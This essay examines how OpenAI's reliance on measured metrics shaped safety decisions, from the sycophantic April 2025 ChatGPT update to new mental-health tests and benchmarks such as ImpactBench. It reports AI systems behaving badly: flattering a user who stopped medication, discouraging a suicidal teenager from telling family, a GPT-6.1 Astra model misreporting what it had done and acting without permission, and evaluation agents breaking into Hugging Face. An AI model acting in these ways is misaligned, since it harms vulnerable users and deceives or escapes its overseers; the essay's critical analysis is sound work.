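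OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because trial users had liked HH, and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

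Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that that version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, which may be true compared with HH. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. So even after the complaints, OpenAI accepted some sycophancy, which it was not yet measuring, to keep improvements it had measured.

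### Did the numbers cause the mistake?

A missed harm is evidence that numbers caused neglect only if someone would have acted without them. Here someone probably would have, because the experts objected before the release and OpenAI gave the trial results as its reason for overruling them.

Commercial pressure might have produced the same decision without any trial. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking how often people used the chatbot was controversial when OpenAI began it in early 2023, because staff had previously cared about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. The metric may have changed what staff valued, but OpenAI had also hired thousands of people by then, many from technology companies that try to keep users on their screens, and they may have already valued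 frequent use when they arrived.

The decision may also have looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI does not say how often its testers had objected to updates that turned out to be harmless. If only one objection in five were correct, and a delay always prevented the harm, delaying would be worthwhile when the harm was more than five times as bad as the delay. A company that thought of flattery as an annoyance might reasonably have gone ahead, but one that knew flattery could encourage someone to stop taking medication should have delayed the update.

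A larger user trial would not have solved the problem. People often like flattery, so it could improve the ratings. The people most at risk were also too rare to affect an average much. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 20,000 people, that would be 14. If all 14 switched from approving of the model to disapproving, its approval rating would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

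Sycophancy could be measured, however. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. OpenAI was already working on its own tests but had not made them part of its release process. The case therefore fits the claim that measured qualities crowd out unmeasured ones better than the claim that companies ignore what they cannot measure.

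An existing test might still have missed the fault. *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, a page on Willison's blog, quotes the researcher Sam Bowman, who describes the 2022 idea of sycophancy as a model answering subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. A model could pass a test for that and still praise a terrible business plan.

### Has a qualitative concern stopped a launch since?

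After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

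OpenAI has kept part of its promise. In April 2025 it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. Seventeen months later, poor results on tests of this kind helped to stop a model that was more capable than anything the company had released. The cyber capabilities behind OpenAI's August slowdown fell within the three categories in its safety framework, but neither fault did, so the company was acting on more than its official list of severe risks.

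But for GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers' judgment matched the numbers. The harder case is one like HH, where the scores look good but experienced staff are still uneasy.

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition from all three groups. The company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company's age checks also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that error rate, checking all of them would let through about 12 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers' objections would have been enough to stop the feature without this measured problem.

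No public case shows OpenAI holding back a model with good scores solely because its testers were uneasy. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since a company has little reason to announce that it rejected one of many candidate versions.

### Harms that nobody was counting

In March 2025, a month before the HH release, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The company did not know how common such conversations were. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

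OpenAI was not measuring this problem, so no favourable score had overruled anyone. Some employees had worried about it much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A permanent test might have kept her concern in front of the people who later built ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have measured too little rather than too much.

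OpenAI had some data on heavy users. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 people and follow 981 others who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea stalled for months. A reminder is easy to add and users can ignore it, so it should have required less evidence than a major change would.

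OpenAI already tested how its models responded to suicidal users, but it missed a weakness that appeared as conversations got longer. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Raine died before OpenAI released the HH update, so the update played no part in his case.

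Testing can also cause harm directly, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

### New tests for distress and emotional reliance

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company added two subjects to its standard safety tests for new models. One was emotional reliance, such as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. The other was mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI also ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 it had been using in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that did not break its rules:

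| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intentions | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

When OpenAI released the August version, it had no score for the two subjects on which that version later did worst. The scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests around situations its models handled badly, so they do not mean that ChatGPT gave a bad answer to 73% of people in distress.

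The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Failures on the mental health test fell by about 90% from the August version to the October version. But when psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations, they found only 39% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse than the August version, so one would expect the clinicians to have found the larger improvement. The two sets of conversations were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. But OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming equally good at helping people. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about which answers were acceptable.

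Counting rare conversations is difficult too. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and about 999 incorrectly. If a company reported the total of about 1,629, its figure would be more than twice the true one. OpenAI warns that small changes in its methods can greatly affect such estimates.

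Later work addressed dangers that build up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short safety notes that let the chatbot take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others, but it does not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

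### Does adding a metric after each harm solve the problem?

Outside researchers confirmed that ChatGPT had become safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found large improvements in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. In this case, measurement broadened the range of harms OpenAI paid attention to, and the company did more work on them.

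The order of events still supports the critics. OpenAI added the tests seven months after the first strange emails and two months after the Raines sued. If a company writes tests only for harms that are already public, each new kind of harm will hurt some users before anyone measures it.

Monitoring real conversations can shorten the delay. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. In the 2026 results that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The overall rate alone would not have revealed either problem. The classifier judged, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate, so the result depends on how much Anthropic thinks Claude should disagree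 with people seeking guidance. Anthropic could also only measure sycophancy this way because it already knew to look for it.

A project led from MIT tries to bring in people who may notice other harms first. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, invite clinicians, teachers, lawyers and others to propose behaviours to test, even if they cannot build a benchmark themselves. The October 2026 version has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and covers subjects such as learning, creativity and social relationships as well as mental health. For each metric, the researchers created three situations, adapted each for a teenager and an adult, and tested ten models, which makes

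809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

One AI model played the user and tried to provoke a failure over six turns, and another judged the result. The tested models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the cases that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the cases that tested for one. These rates do not estimate everyday performance, because users do not usually try to make a chatbot fail. When human experts checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the AI judge's 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about half of all cases here), was 0.667, where 1 is perfect.

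ImpactBench may catch some harms before they lead to lawsuits, but its conversations last only six turns, whereas some people became attached to ChatGPT over months, and its simulated users cannot become lonely or dependent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that most existing work of this kind focuses on mental and emotional well-being. Chatbots' failures have been most visible there, so researchers may be responding to known harms, as companies do.

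New safety metrics also compete with older commercial ones. In October 2025, the month OpenAI announced its tests for emotional reliance, Turley told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A safety test can set a minimum standard, but a company pursuing that goal has a reason to make its chatbot as pleasing as the test allows.

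OpenAI has sometimes disappointed users who liked an agreeable chatbot. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that it kept to this plan despite protests from devoted users, who had saved the model once before. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, so retiring it would barely affect the company's usage figures.
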